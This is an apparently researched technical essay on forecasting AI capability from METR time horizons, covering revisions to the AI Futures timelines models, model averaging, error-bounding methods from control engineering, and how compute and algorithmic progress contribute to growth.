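In December 2025 the project replaced this model with the AI Futures Model. The new model relates the time horizon to effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, and makes further algorithmic progress harder to achieve as research goes on. It moved full coding automation about 3 to 5 years later than its predecessor. With median settings, the old model put a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the accelerating curve and September 2028 on the exponential one, and the new model puts it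 in December 2031. Lifland's breakdown of the five-year difference can be sorted by type of error:

| Change | Delay | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter estimates | About 1 year | Parameter |
| Less help from AI before coding is automated | About 2 years | Structural, partly a coding mistake |
| Slower future growth in compute and staff | About 1 year | Input |
| Research limited by compute for experiments | About 1 year | Structural |

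New data account for about 0.6 years of this, because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the old median settings implied. Structural changes account for up to three years, though their effect depends on the other settings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author who uses the same model with different parameters, said his own date had shifted roughly from 2027 to 2029. When he replaced the accelerating trend with an exponential one and kept everything else fixed, his date moved from 2029 to 2034.

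Three months later, the medians moved earlier again in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The update forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, at which a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

This time the revision came mostly from data, but partly from judgement. The project switched to METR's newer suite and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four months per doubling, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

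There is no outcome yet to compare the forecast with, so these shifts measure how much it depends on data and modelling choices. For the superhuman coder, the December model gives only a 9% chance of arrival before the old model's median. But Lifland's original 80% range was 2025 to 2039, which contains every later median. The broad parameter ranges had covered some of the structural error, although the median itself was not robust.

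### Averaging the candidates

Instead of choosing one model, a forecaster can average their predictions:

p(y) = w₁ × p₁(y) + w₂ × p₂(y) + …

Here p₁ is the first model's probability distribution for the outcome y, w₁ is its weight, and the weights sum to 1. In Bayesian model averaging, each weight is proportional to the model's prior probability times the probability of the observed data under that model. The average includes each model's own uncertainty and the disagreement between models.

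When the models fit about equally well, the prior determines the result. In the five-system example, the maximised likelihoods of the slowing, straight and accelerating curves are in the ratio 1.29 to 1 to 0.74. A forecaster who starts with Lifland's 45% on the accelerating curve ends with 37% on it. A forecaster who swaps the weights of the accelerating and slowing curves starts with 10% on the accelerating curve and ends with 7%. Only the accelerating curve's central forecast exceeds one working year by the end of 2027. If we ignore the scatter within each model, the probability of passing that mark is therefore the accelerating curve's final weight, 37% or 7%.

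Averaging also assumes that one of the candidates is right, or close to it. Lifland's original weights did not protect against the coding mistake or the missing limit on experiments, because all three curves shared these flaws. If none of the candidates is close to right, more data usually concentrates the weights on the least bad one, and the averaged interval narrows even though that candidate is wrong.

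The project now explicitly averages three estimates of when the automated coder will arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, base them on time horizons, AI company revenue and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers. Each author chose their own weights for the three, giving uplift the most. In the simplest uplift calculation, Kokotajlo takes today's uplift as 2, expects the excess over 1 to double every five months, and puts the automated coder at an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow 19-fold, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

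The three methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three methods feed the same model of research and future compute, and the same person chose the parameters. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before setting his own values for it.

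A forecaster can reserve some probability for the possibility that every candidate model is wrong, and spread it over a wide range of outcomes. Halstead did something similar, lowering the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Lifland moves his median later to allow for unknown mistakes. No data determine the size of either adjustment, but readers can see the adjustments and disagree with them.

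### Trying many specifications and reporting one

A forecaster also chooses the starting year, the task suite, the AI systems to include and the success rate. In the worked example, the four selections of systems gave prediction intervals ranging from a factor of 3.1 each way to a factor of 91. If a forecaster tries all four and publishes only the narrowest interval, it leaves out the uncertainty shown by the other three fits, because its formula treats the selection as fixed in advance.

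Choosing the most striking result also biases the estimate. Suppose 20 specifications gave independent, unbiased, normally distributed estimates of growth with equal standard errors. The largest estimate would be too high by about 1.9 standard errors on average, close to the edge of a 95% interval. Real specifications share most of their data, so the bias is smaller, but it can't be calculated unless the forecaster discloses which specifications they tried.

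Forecasters can avoid this by committing to a specification before seeing the results, or by publishing every specification they consider defensible along with the full range of projections. Lifland and Jurkovic did part of this for the doubling time, listing estimates of 7, 3.5 and 2.5 months from different records and using a range wide enough to include them all.

*The Validation Crisis*, a self-published book (Saks, 2026), proposes widening forecast intervals with a correction from finance for investors who test many trading strategies and report the best. Saks predicted that the method would widen one prominent forecast's interval by a factor of at least 2.3, but the actual factor was 1.285. Saks acknowledges that the financial version assumes independent, stable returns and requires knowing how many specifications were tried, which AI forecasters rarely disclose.

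## Methods from system identification for bounding what a model omits

Halstead and Lifland adjusted their forecasts for mistakes nobody had found yet, and chose the size of the adjustments by judgement. Control engineers face a similar problem. They use a simplified model of a machine to design a controller that has to work on the real machine, so they need to know how much the model leaves out. Since the late 1980s they have developed several ways to estimate or bound this error.

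The engineering works below do not apply their methods to AI. The calculations with METR's time horizons are illustrations based on the five systems from 2025, not published results.

| Method | What it assumes | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Residual tests | A correct model leaves residuals with no pattern | Pass or fail |
| Model error model | A second model can describe what the first leaves out | The simple model with a band around it |
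| Set membership | No error exceeds a stated limit | Every model within the limit, without probabilities |
| Stochastic embedding | The omitted part is a random process of a stated kind | An expected error that includes the omitted part |
| Sign-perturbed sums | The model has the right form, and its errors are independent and symmetric around zero | An exact confidence region for the parameters |

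### Testing the residuals

If a model captures everything predictable in a record, its residuals follow no pattern. Engineers call such a sequence white noise. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 6*, describes three tests for it. The first checks whether residuals predict later residuals. For N residuals ε, let

r(τ) = (1/N) × Σ ε(t) × ε(t+τ)

where τ is the lag, the number of steps between the two residuals. The test statistic for the first m lags is

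N × [ r(1)² + … + r(m)² ] / r(0)²

In a long record of white noise, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. With one lag, the modeller rejects the model at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 3.84.

The second test counts sign changes. White noise changes sign about every second step, so if c is the number of changes, (2c − N)/√N should usually lie between −1.96 and 1.96. The third test checks for a correlation between the residuals and earlier inputs, which would mean the model omits part of the inputs' effect. For a single lag, the statistic is N times the squared correlation, and the threshold is again 3.84.

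The residuals of the five-system line alternate in sign: −0.23, +0.35, −0.21, +0.22 and −0.13 doublings. The ratio r(1)/r(0) is −0.81, which gives a statistic of 3.2. The line therefore passes the first test at the 5% level but would fail at the 10% level, where the threshold is 2.71. The signs change four times, which gives 1.34 on the second test, so the line passes that test too.

These thresholds are unreliable for five points. Fitting a line forces the residuals to balance each other, so even independent errors would give an average r(1)/r(0) of −0.38 instead of zero. With normally distributed errors, a value of −0.81 or lower would occur about 4% of the time, so whether the line fails the test is borderline. The "steps" also vary between 36 and 109 days, and the alternating signs may only reflect a lasting difference between Anthropic and OpenAI.

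The line can't fail the third test if the release date is the input, because least squares always makes the residuals uncorrelated with the date. A useful test needs an input that the line leaves out, such as training computation. With only five systems, though, the correlation would have to exceed 0.88 for the test to reject the line.

### A wrong model that passes

Long records do not solve the problem. *Linear Time-Invariant Models of Non-linear Time-varying Systems* (Ljung, 2001) shows this with a simulation of a long, thin body turning around a fixed point. The input is a turning force, and the output is the speed of rotation around one of the body's axes. When the force acts almost exactly around that axis, the output depends almost linearly on the input. In a second experiment, Ljung tilted the force by 0.1 radians, about six degrees. This made rotations around the different axes affect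 each other, so the system became strongly nonlinear.

Ljung fitted a linear model to 10,000 data points from each experiment. Both models passed the residual tests, and both had narrow uncertainty bands.

| Experiment | Variation explained one step ahead | Variation explained in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear | 100% | 99.39% |
| Strongly nonlinear | 99.97% | 0.13% |

The second model was useless for simulation, but the tests on its residuals did not detect this. Those tests use only correlations, and for almost any record whose statistics settle over time, some linear model with added noise reproduces all the correlations. The fitting procedure finds that model and treats the nonlinear part of the motion as noise. More data shrinks the uncertainty band towards zero around the same wrong model.

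If the tests find no convincing evidence against the model's form, the modeller usually treats the form as correct and calculates a confidence interval for its parameters. With a 99% interval, the modeller demands near-certainty about the parameters but accepts the form merely because the tests did not reject it. A wrong form is more likely to pass the tests when there are fewer data.

### Delivering the error along with the model

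Ljung's alternative is to model the error explicitly:

1. Fit the simple model.
2. Calculate its residuals.
3. Fit a second, more flexible model that relates the inputs to those residuals.
4. Deliver the simple model together with the range of errors that the second model allows.

The second model is the model error model. A standard residual test amounts to checking whether a linear error model differs clearly from zero. Reporting the error model's whole range shows how large the error could be even when the test detects no clear difference.

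A linear error model would miss the same nonlinear effects as the simple model, so Ljung allows the error to be nonlinear and to change over time. Instead of describing it in detail, the modeller estimates only its possible size:

size of error ≤ gain × size of input + offset

One simple way to estimate the gain is to divide each residual by the size of the last d inputs, take the largest ratio in the record, and multiply it by √d to allow for several large errors in a row. Ljung tried this on 200 simulated systems that were nonlinear, noisy and changing over time, and the estimates differed from the true gains by 34% (root mean square). For the rotating body, the resulting band stayed narrow in the nearly linear experiment but became so wide in the other that it showed no linear model could be trusted.

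Ljung considered 34% surprisingly good, because a record contains so few of the possible inputs. If the output depends on 20 past inputs and each can take ten distinguishable values, there are 10²⁰ combinations. Ten thousand observations cover at most one in 10¹⁶ of them. Without reliable prior knowledge, no method can guarantee how the system behaves for the remaining combinations.

This procedure resembles a game between a model builder and a control designer. The builder first provides the simple model and the band. The designer then chooses a controller that has to work for every system in the band, as if an opponent would pick the worst one. The controller may fail if the band is so narrow that the real system may lie outside it, but if the band is too wide, there may be no controller that satisfies the designer.

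A model builder can do better by knowing what the controller's designer needs. Gevers's *Connecting identification and robust control* shows that the model has to be accurate at the frequencies where the controller acts strongly, while larger errors at other frequencies do no harm. The builder and the designer should plan their work together, because a controller designed around the model's weaknesses can tolerate a larger error.

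A single error figure can't serve every planner. A planner who will revise a policy after every new measurement can tolerate a very wide error band for 2027, because the next few measurements can be used to correct the policy. One who must commit now to a three-year policy has to account for the whole band.

### Adding curvature to the five-system line

The simplest error model for the five-system line is a curve. Let the measured log horizon be

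y = line + c × q(x)

q(x) = (x − 115)² − 49.6 × (x − 115) − 9,094

where x is the number of days since the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The last two terms of q keep the fitted line unchanged, so c measures only how much the trend bends away from it. A positive c means acceleration.

Least squares gives a c of −0.0000149, with a standard error of 0.0000192, so the estimate is 0.77 standard errors below zero. With five points and three fitted parameters, it would have to be 4.30 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. A forecaster who uses this test to decide whether to include curvature would therefore keep the straight line.

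The 95% interval for c runs from −0.0000977 to +0.0000680. On 31 December 2027, q(x) is about 800,600, so at the ends of this interval the trend could lie 78 doublings below the line or 54 above it. On the release date of Claude Opus 4.6, only 73 days after the last system in the fit, the range is already 3.2 doublings below to 2.2 above.

The factor of 2⁵⁴ shows how little nine months of data can reveal about curvature, and is not a credible forecast. The line grows by 3.1 doublings a year, and the test would detect a change only if that rate rose or fell by about 22 doublings a year within a single year. Passing such a test is therefore no evidence that the growth rate is steady, and it provides no useful bound on the error.

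The best-fitting curve is also implausible. It peaks at a horizon of 6.8 hours in April 2026, then falls to eight minutes by the end of 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 had already exceeded that peak in February 2026, with a horizon of 12 hours.

A longer record constrains the curvature much better:

| Record | Best-fitting curve, end of 2027 | 95% interval for the curve's distance from the line |
|---|---|---|
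| Five systems from 2025 | 12 doublings below its line | −78 to +54 doublings |
| The same plus GPT-4 | 3.4 doublings above its line | −5.3 to +12.2 doublings |

With GPT-4 included, the test could detect a change of about 1.5 doublings per year within a year. The estimated curvature also changes sign, from slowing to accelerating, but still doesn't differ significantly from zero.

The longer record makes the curvature estimate more precise, but it does not show whether growth has followed a single smooth curve since March 2023. If growth instead sped up once in 2024 and has been steady since, the fitted curve wrongly extends that one change into continuing acceleration. It then projects a horizon of about 1,690 hours at the end of 2027, compared with 529 hours for the straight line through the 2025 systems.

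### Keeping every line within a stated distance

Set membership is how engineers compute a guaranteed bound. The forecaster assumes that every measurement lies within a distance δ of the true line and finds every line that satisfies this. For a line a + bx, each measurement y adds two conditions:

y − δ ≤ a + bx ≤ y + δ

Suppose δ is 0.5 doublings, so each measured horizon may be up to 41% above or 29% below the line. For any two systems, the slope can't exceed

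(later y − earlier y + 2δ) / days between them

The smallest of these limits over all pairs is the steepest slope allowed. It comes from o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose log horizons are 6.919 and 8.322:

(8.322 − 6.919 + 1) / 222 = 0.0108 doublings a day

This is a doubling time of 92 days. Subtracting 2δ instead of adding it gives a lower limit, and the largest of these comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5:

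(8.322 − 5.907 − 1) / 273 = 0.0052 doublings a day

The slowest allowed line therefore has a doubling time of 193 days. Extending the allowed lines to the end of 2027 gives horizons from 59 to 2,380 hours. Repeating the calculation with other values of δ shows how much this range depends on δ.

| Assumed limit δ | Doubling times allowed | Horizon at end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.29 doublings | No line survives | None |
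| 0.3 doublings | 111–124 days | 416–795 hours |
| 0.5 doublings | 92–193 days | 59–2,380 hours |
| 1 doubling | 65–658 days | 6–37,000 hours |

The width of the bound depends mostly on the assumed limit. *H∞ set membership identification* (Milanese and Taragna, 2005) explains that no finite error bound is possible without prior assumptions about the system and the noise. In the paper, the assumptions count as validated if at least one system satisfies them and fits the data, though future data may still invalidate them. A limit of 0.3 doublings passes this check. It gives the most precise forecast in the table because it is almost too strict for any line to meet, so that precision is a poor reason for confidence.

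The forecaster should also set the error limit above the smallest value compatible with the data. Lauricella and Fagiano (2018), in *Guaranteed simulation error bounds for linear time invariant systems identified from data*, also compute this smallest value and prove that, under their assumptions, it approaches the true limit from below as data accumulate. A finite record usually misses the worst case, so they multiply the computed value by a factor above 1, which the user chooses based on confidence that the experiment was informative enough. For the five AI systems, 0.29 doublings is likewise only a minimum, which a sixth system can raise but not lower.

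A δ of 0.5 may be too small, because the upper 95% limits of METR's intervals are about 0.8 doublings above the estimate for o3 and 1.2 above it for Claude Opus 4.5. Since the systems share much of this error, a forecaster could reasonably use a δ smaller than these limits for departures from the line, but would then need a separate allowance for the shared error.

The bound assigns no probabilities, so a horizon of 60 hours is as compatible with the assumptions as one of 400. Anyone who needs a single number can use the centre of the range, which minimises the largest possible error. The range runs from 59 to 2,380 hours, and its centre, measured in doublings, is 376 hours, at most 2.7 doublings from the value on any surviving line. The regression interval extends 4.4 doublings each way. Set membership gives a narrower range because it rules out errors above 0.5 doublings, which the regression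 allows, so the
narrower range doesn't mean that set membership is more accurate.

Adding a measurement can only remove lines. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 719 minutes removes the slowest ones, so the range of allowed doubling times narrows to 92–134 days and the lower bound for the end of 2027 rises from 59 to 307 hours. With the 870 minutes first reported for the same system, the lower bound would be 545 hours. The method is sensitive to single measurements, and a bad one can remove the true line. It handles censored measurements easily, because a horizon of "at least 16 hours", such as Claude Mythos Preview's, adds a lower limit without an upper one.

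All these bounds still assume a straight line. Suppose the growth rate can also rise or fall by up to one doubling a year in each year after the last measurement. Over the 2.1 years from Claude Opus 4.5 to the end of 2027, this adds up to

½ × 1 × 2.1² = 2.2 doublings

in each direction. With δ at 0.5, the range widens from 59–2,380 hours to about 13–11,000 hours.

Gevers doubts that such hard limits are usually worth having. Most disturbances are occasionally much larger than normal, so a limit they never exceed has to be very wide and leads to excessively cautious designs. Gevers prefers a soft bound that holds with sufficiently high probability. In AI forecasting, the advantage of hard limits is that readers can see exactly which assumption produced the range and try another.

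### Treating the omitted part as random

A soft bound needs a probability distribution for what the model leaves out. In stochastic embedding, which Gevers describes, the true system is the simple model plus a random omitted part with an average of zero. The omitted part consists of further responses to past inputs. An input from k steps ago has a response coefficient with variance

α × λᵏ

where α sets the overall size of the omitted effects and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly they fade.

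The modeller fits the simple model by least squares, then estimates α, λ and the noise variance by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed data most probable. The resulting expected squared error has two parts. The part due to noise shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of observations, while the part due to the omitted responses generally remains however many observations there are.

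The method estimates the typical size of the omitted effects without estimating the effects themselves. Gevers argues that fitting parameters to these effects just produces a larger model, which is "cheating in some sense". By this standard, the curvature term above only makes the trend more flexible, and the new trend's error is still unknown. Ljung's approach avoids this objection when it estimates only the size of the error.

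Statisticians have a close relative of this method. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), Kennedy and O'Hagan write a measurement as

measurement = ρ × model output + discrepancy + noise

where ρ is a scaling factor. The discrepancy is a Gaussian process, a random curve whose values at nearby points tend to be similar. The modeller specifies how large and how smooth the curve is likely to be, estimates it together with the model's parameters, and carries its uncertainty into the prediction.

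Someone forecasting AI capability could add a discrepancy term to a trend line, but the long-range interval would depend largely on the random process chosen for that term. In one model, the gap between the true trend and the line has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings at every date. In another, the growth rate follows a random walk and has a standard deviation of one doubling per year after one year, so the gap has a standard deviation of √(t³/3) doublings after t years.

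| Discrepancy process | Typical gap over nine months | 95% range after 2.1 years |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of constant typical size | 0.5 doublings | ±1.0 doublings |
| Wandering growth rate | 0.37 doublings | ±3.4 doublings |

The last column counts only the discrepancy, measured from the end of the record. Over nine months, the two processes produce gaps too similar in size for five noisy measurements to distinguish. By the end of 2027, the first allows a factor of 2 in each direction and the second a factor of 11. With so few data, the forecaster's prior beliefs about how progress changes determine most of the added uncertainty. The second process is easier to defend because better training methods and larger research budgets have lasting effects, but the data from five systems don't establish its size.

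Reinelt, Garulli and Ljung (2002), in *Comparing different approaches to model error modeling in robust identification*, compared stochastic embedding, model error models and set membership. The first two methods are statistical, while set membership assumes errors that are unknown but bounded. The test system had a nonlinearity, so every linear model was certain to omit something. Reinelt and colleagues also showed how to combine approaches by applying set membership inside a model error model. The modeller fits the simple model first, then finds every error model compatible with the assumed bounds.

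This combination would suit AI forecasts better than a hard limit on the capability trend itself. A forecaster could publish an ordinary trend and state separately how far, and how fast, progress might depart from it. *Model Error Modeling and Stochastic Embedding* also lets the error model vary over time and estimates the probability distribution of the errors. A time-varying error model is attractive for AI because the error may grow as systems approach the end of a task suite, but estimating a changing distribution takes more data than estimating a fixed one.

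### Exact confidence regions from few points

The sign-perturbed sums method, developed by Csáji, Campi and Weyer, gives confidence regions that are exact for any number of observations, whereas many statistical formulas hold only approximately for short records. The errors must be independent and symmetric around zero, so that each error is as likely to be +0.2 as −0.2, but they don't have to follow a normal distribution.

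To test a candidate line, the forecaster calculates its residuals and forms two sums:

Σ residual and Σ residual × date

The forecaster then flips the signs of some residuals at random, recalculates the sums, and repeats this for many sign patterns. The method ranks the resulting sets of sums, along with the original set, by their combined size, scaled to account for the spread of the dates. For the true line, flipping signs makes no systematic difference, so the original set is equally likely to take any rank. For a badly wrong line, the residuals are mostly positive, mostly negative, or trend with the date, and flipping their signs makes the sums smaller. The forecaster drops every line whose original set ranks among the k largest of the m sets, including the original, so the remaining region contains the true line with probability exactly 1 − k/m.

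For five systems there are 2⁵, or 32, sign patterns. Reversing every sign leaves the size of the sums unchanged, so only 16 are distinct. Dropping a line only when it ranks first gives a region with a confidence of 15/16, or 94%. That region is unbounded because, for every slope, it includes some line that passes close to one of the five points. Dropping lines that rank first or second gives a bounded region but lowers the confidence to 14/16, or 87.5%.

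The 95% interval from the worked regression, 76 to 257 days, is therefore finite only because the t-distribution assumes normal errors. Without that assumption, this method can't bound the doubling time at 94% confidence from five points. A record with 20 systems would avoid the problem because it would have over half a million different sign patterns.

The method's guarantee covers the parameters of a line if a line is the right form, but it doesn't cover a future bend. The errors of systems from one company are probably also dependent, which breaks the guarantee even for the slope. To allow for this, a forecaster could flip the signs of each company's residuals together, but with only Anthropic and OpenAI in the data, that leaves just two different patterns. The method is best used on long series with many developers, to check whether the ordinary regression interval is too narrow.

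### What does not carry over

Schoukens and Ljung advise designing the experiment to cover the model's intended use, then validating the model on a rich set of new data from the same range. Forecasters can't follow this advice because nobody can rerun the history of AI.

Gevers shows why the choice of inputs matters even without noise. In one example, the true system is stable and depends on two past outputs, but the model uses only one. Fitting the model in separate experiments with a slow, a medium and a fast wave as input gave three different models. Each was exact at the frequency used to fit it and wrong at others. A simple controller designed from the fast-wave model would have made the stable system unstable. In the history of AI, compute, money and research effort have mostly risen together, which leaves only one combined input record. A model fitted to that record may fail if compute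 growth slows while research continues.

The dynamics also differ. Lauricella and Fagiano assume a stable system, in which the effects of past conditions fade. Milanese and Taragna's survey includes a similar assumption, that a system's response to an input shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step. In Lauricella and Fagiano's setting, if the noise limit is correct and the model is rich enough, the smallest achievable error from noisy starting measurements shrinks as the prediction reaches further ahead, because the present state matters less and the known inputs determine the distant future.

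AI capability does not tend to return to a fixed level after a shock, because later systems inherit earlier gains. Errors in estimates of the present level and growth rate therefore persist or accumulate. A forecaster could apply the bounds from system identification to the growth rate, assuming that it returns to normal after a shock, but an error in the estimated normal rate would still accumulate every year.

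The assumptions about data are demanding too. Lauricella and Fagiano require that, with enough measurements, the record comes arbitrarily close to every situation the system could produce. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the conditions behind their guarantee from a finite record. An engineer can make these conditions plausible by testing a machine over its full operating range. A forecaster can't do the same for a 2027 projection, because the range includes AI systems more capable than any in the record.

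Schoukens and Ljung warn against extrapolating without physical insight because of the same problem. A few points are enough to determine a whole plane, but a curved surface can have any shape outside the region that was measured. For AI, the missing insight would be a well-tested account of how compute, research effort and algorithms produce capability, including what happens when one of them slows.

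## Separating the effects of compute, research effort and algorithms

A trend line doesn't show how much of the past growth in capability came from compute, research effort or better algorithms. A forecaster needs to know this if one of them slows while the others continue.

### Why the historical record can't separate the inputs

Suppose that the log of the time horizon, y, depends on two inputs:

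y = a + b₁ × log(compute) + b₂ × log(research effort)

If the log of compute rises by g₁ every year and the log of research effort by g₂, then after t years

y = constant + (b₁g₁ + b₂g₂) × t

The data determine the total slope, b₁g₁ + b₂g₂, but infinitely many pairs of b₁ and b₂ give the same slope. The two coefficients are therefore not identifiable, meaning that different values of each can predict the same data. This is true no matter how many AI systems METR measures or how precisely it measures them.

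For illustration, let compute double twice a year and research effort grow by a factor of 1.6 a year, or 0.68 doublings. The line through the five systems from 2025 rises by 3.1 doublings a year. Three explanations that fit it equally well give different forecasts if compute growth halves:

| Source of past growth | b₁ | b₂ | Doublings a year if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 1.55 | 0 | 1.55 |
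| Half from each | 0.78 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Research effort only | 0 | 4.6 | 3.1 |

After three years, the first and last forecasts differ by 4.65 doublings, a factor of 25 in time horizon. The residuals are the same for all three explanations, so they can't be used to predict this divergence.

Real inputs don't rise in perfectly straight lines, so the record contains a little information about each coefficient. If two inputs have a correlation of r, the standard error of each coefficient is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be with uncorrelated inputs. At a correlation of 0.99, that is a factor of seven, and offsetting it would take about 50 times as much data.

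The record lacks excitation, which is enough variation in a system's inputs to separate their effects. An engineer can create it by changing one input at a time. Ho and colleagues found some within families of AI systems. Developers often train small and large versions of a system with the same algorithms and data, so the differences within a family show the effect of compute alone.

### A model of what happens when compute slows

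Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a simple rule for converting compute growth into time-horizon growth. They first assume that the horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. Let γ be the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more effective compute, and let "growth" mean the yearly change in a quantity's logarithm. Then

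growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Next, they assume that developers find better algorithms by running experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This ratio stays constant only if its top and bottom grow at the same rate, which means that

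growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If algorithms improve faster than this, new ideas become harder to find and progress slows back towards this rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of any gap closes within months, so they ignore the adjustment period.

They also assume that developers divide their research and development compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. C and E then grow at the same rate as the total, and

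growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Since λ and β are constants, γ must have been constant too. If it remains so, then

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. The forecaster needs only the two past growth rates and doesn't have to estimate γ, λ or β.

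In the two-input equation, this means setting b₂ to zero. The other explanations fit the historical record equally well, so the record can't justify that choice, and the claim that compute causes the growth comes from the assumptions.

### The delay under OpenAI's projection

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under that projection, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than under a simple extrapolation of the trend.

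More distant milestones have longer delays because more of the growth towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose growth falls from three doublings a year to one. A milestone that is three doublings away when growth slows arrives two years late, and a milestone that is six doublings away arrives four years late.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model by comparing AI systems of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If γ is constant, the log of the time horizon should rise linearly with the log of training compute, with the same slope in every family. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each system used its training compute.

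The fit supports a constant γ over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it doesn't show where better algorithms come from. The points level off only slightly at the top, yet when Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, the fit improved to 97% and the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

Leaving out research staff appears to matter less. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues modelled algorithmic progress as depending on both experimental compute and staff, and assumed that staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year, as they have at OpenAI. Halving compute growth then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But their formula fixes in advance how easily researchers can make up for missing compute, which is one of the main points in dispute.

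The model also excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without any more compute. In the main version, research labour has no effect, so adding a million automated researchers would not change the forecast. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast would stop applying if such an acceleration began. METR's tentative estimate that AI use caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that research labour does matter. The projected seven-year delay therefore depends on both OpenAI's spending plan and compute remaining the bottleneck.

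### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute it takes each year to reach the same capability. A rate of 3× a year means the compute needed falls to a third each year. Recent central estimates run from about 3× to 60× a year.

Whitfill and colleagues obtained 3.5× by estimating how much of the growth in time horizons compute alone would explain and attributing the rest to algorithms. Ho and colleagues did the same with their capability scores and got about 6×. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, uses a more direct method. It tracks the least training compute that any AI system had needed to reach each of several scores on an index of benchmarks, and fits a line to each decline. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*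 compares these estimates and adds its author's own guess.

| Estimate | Central rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2–37× (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× (across three families) |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10× | 2–50× (80% interval) |
| MIRI, median of the lines | 16× | |
| MIRI, weighted average of the lines | 57× | |
| MIRI, overall judgement | 20× | 2–200× (80% interval) |

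Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. MIRI measures catch-up, or how quickly later developers can match an existing system with less compute. Those developers can train on the existing system's outputs (distillation). Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier system's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Distillation requires a system that already exists, so catch-up probably overstates how much algorithmic progress will advance the frontier. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled systems because compute spent on other systems could distort the relation between a system's capability and its own training compute.

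Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the direction of the comparison. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) compares the extra compute that 2020 algorithms would need to match 2024 performance with the compute that 2024 algorithms would save in matching 2020 performance. These amounts differ if an improvement saves more at larger scales. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the choice of benchmark and target score could change an estimate about tenfold, with harder targets giving faster estimated progress.

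The data are also sparse. Ho and colleagues could measure the effect of compute in only three families, with four Llama systems each. The Llama 2 family implies algorithmic progress of 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 implies 20×. The lines in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* vary even more, from 2× to 30,000× a year. Removing the steepest line lowers the weighted average from 57× to 25×. A critic attributed the result to two systems that used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, but removing both left the median at 16× and lowered the average only to 44×.

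Developers' decisions can also bias the estimates, because a developer can test its algorithms in small experiments before deciding how much data and compute to use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, simulated this bias with true progress set at 45% a year. The standard method estimated 93% when developers with better algorithms tended to use less data (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they tended to use more (+0.5).

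Whitfill also compared a widely cited 2024 estimate, about 3× a year, with controlled experiments. In the experiments, extra data helped far more than the historical fit implied. If selection bias explained the whole difference, the estimated growth rate would be about nine times too high, and the estimate would fall from 3× to about 1.13× a year. Whitfill presents this only as a first pass, since the two studies could differ for many other reasons.

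### When better algorithms depend on scale

All the estimates in the table treat algorithmic progress as separate from compute, but some improvements help more in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ablation experiments, removing individual improvements from small AI systems and measuring how much more compute the systems then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave 21.7×, but together the improvements saved only 7.9×.

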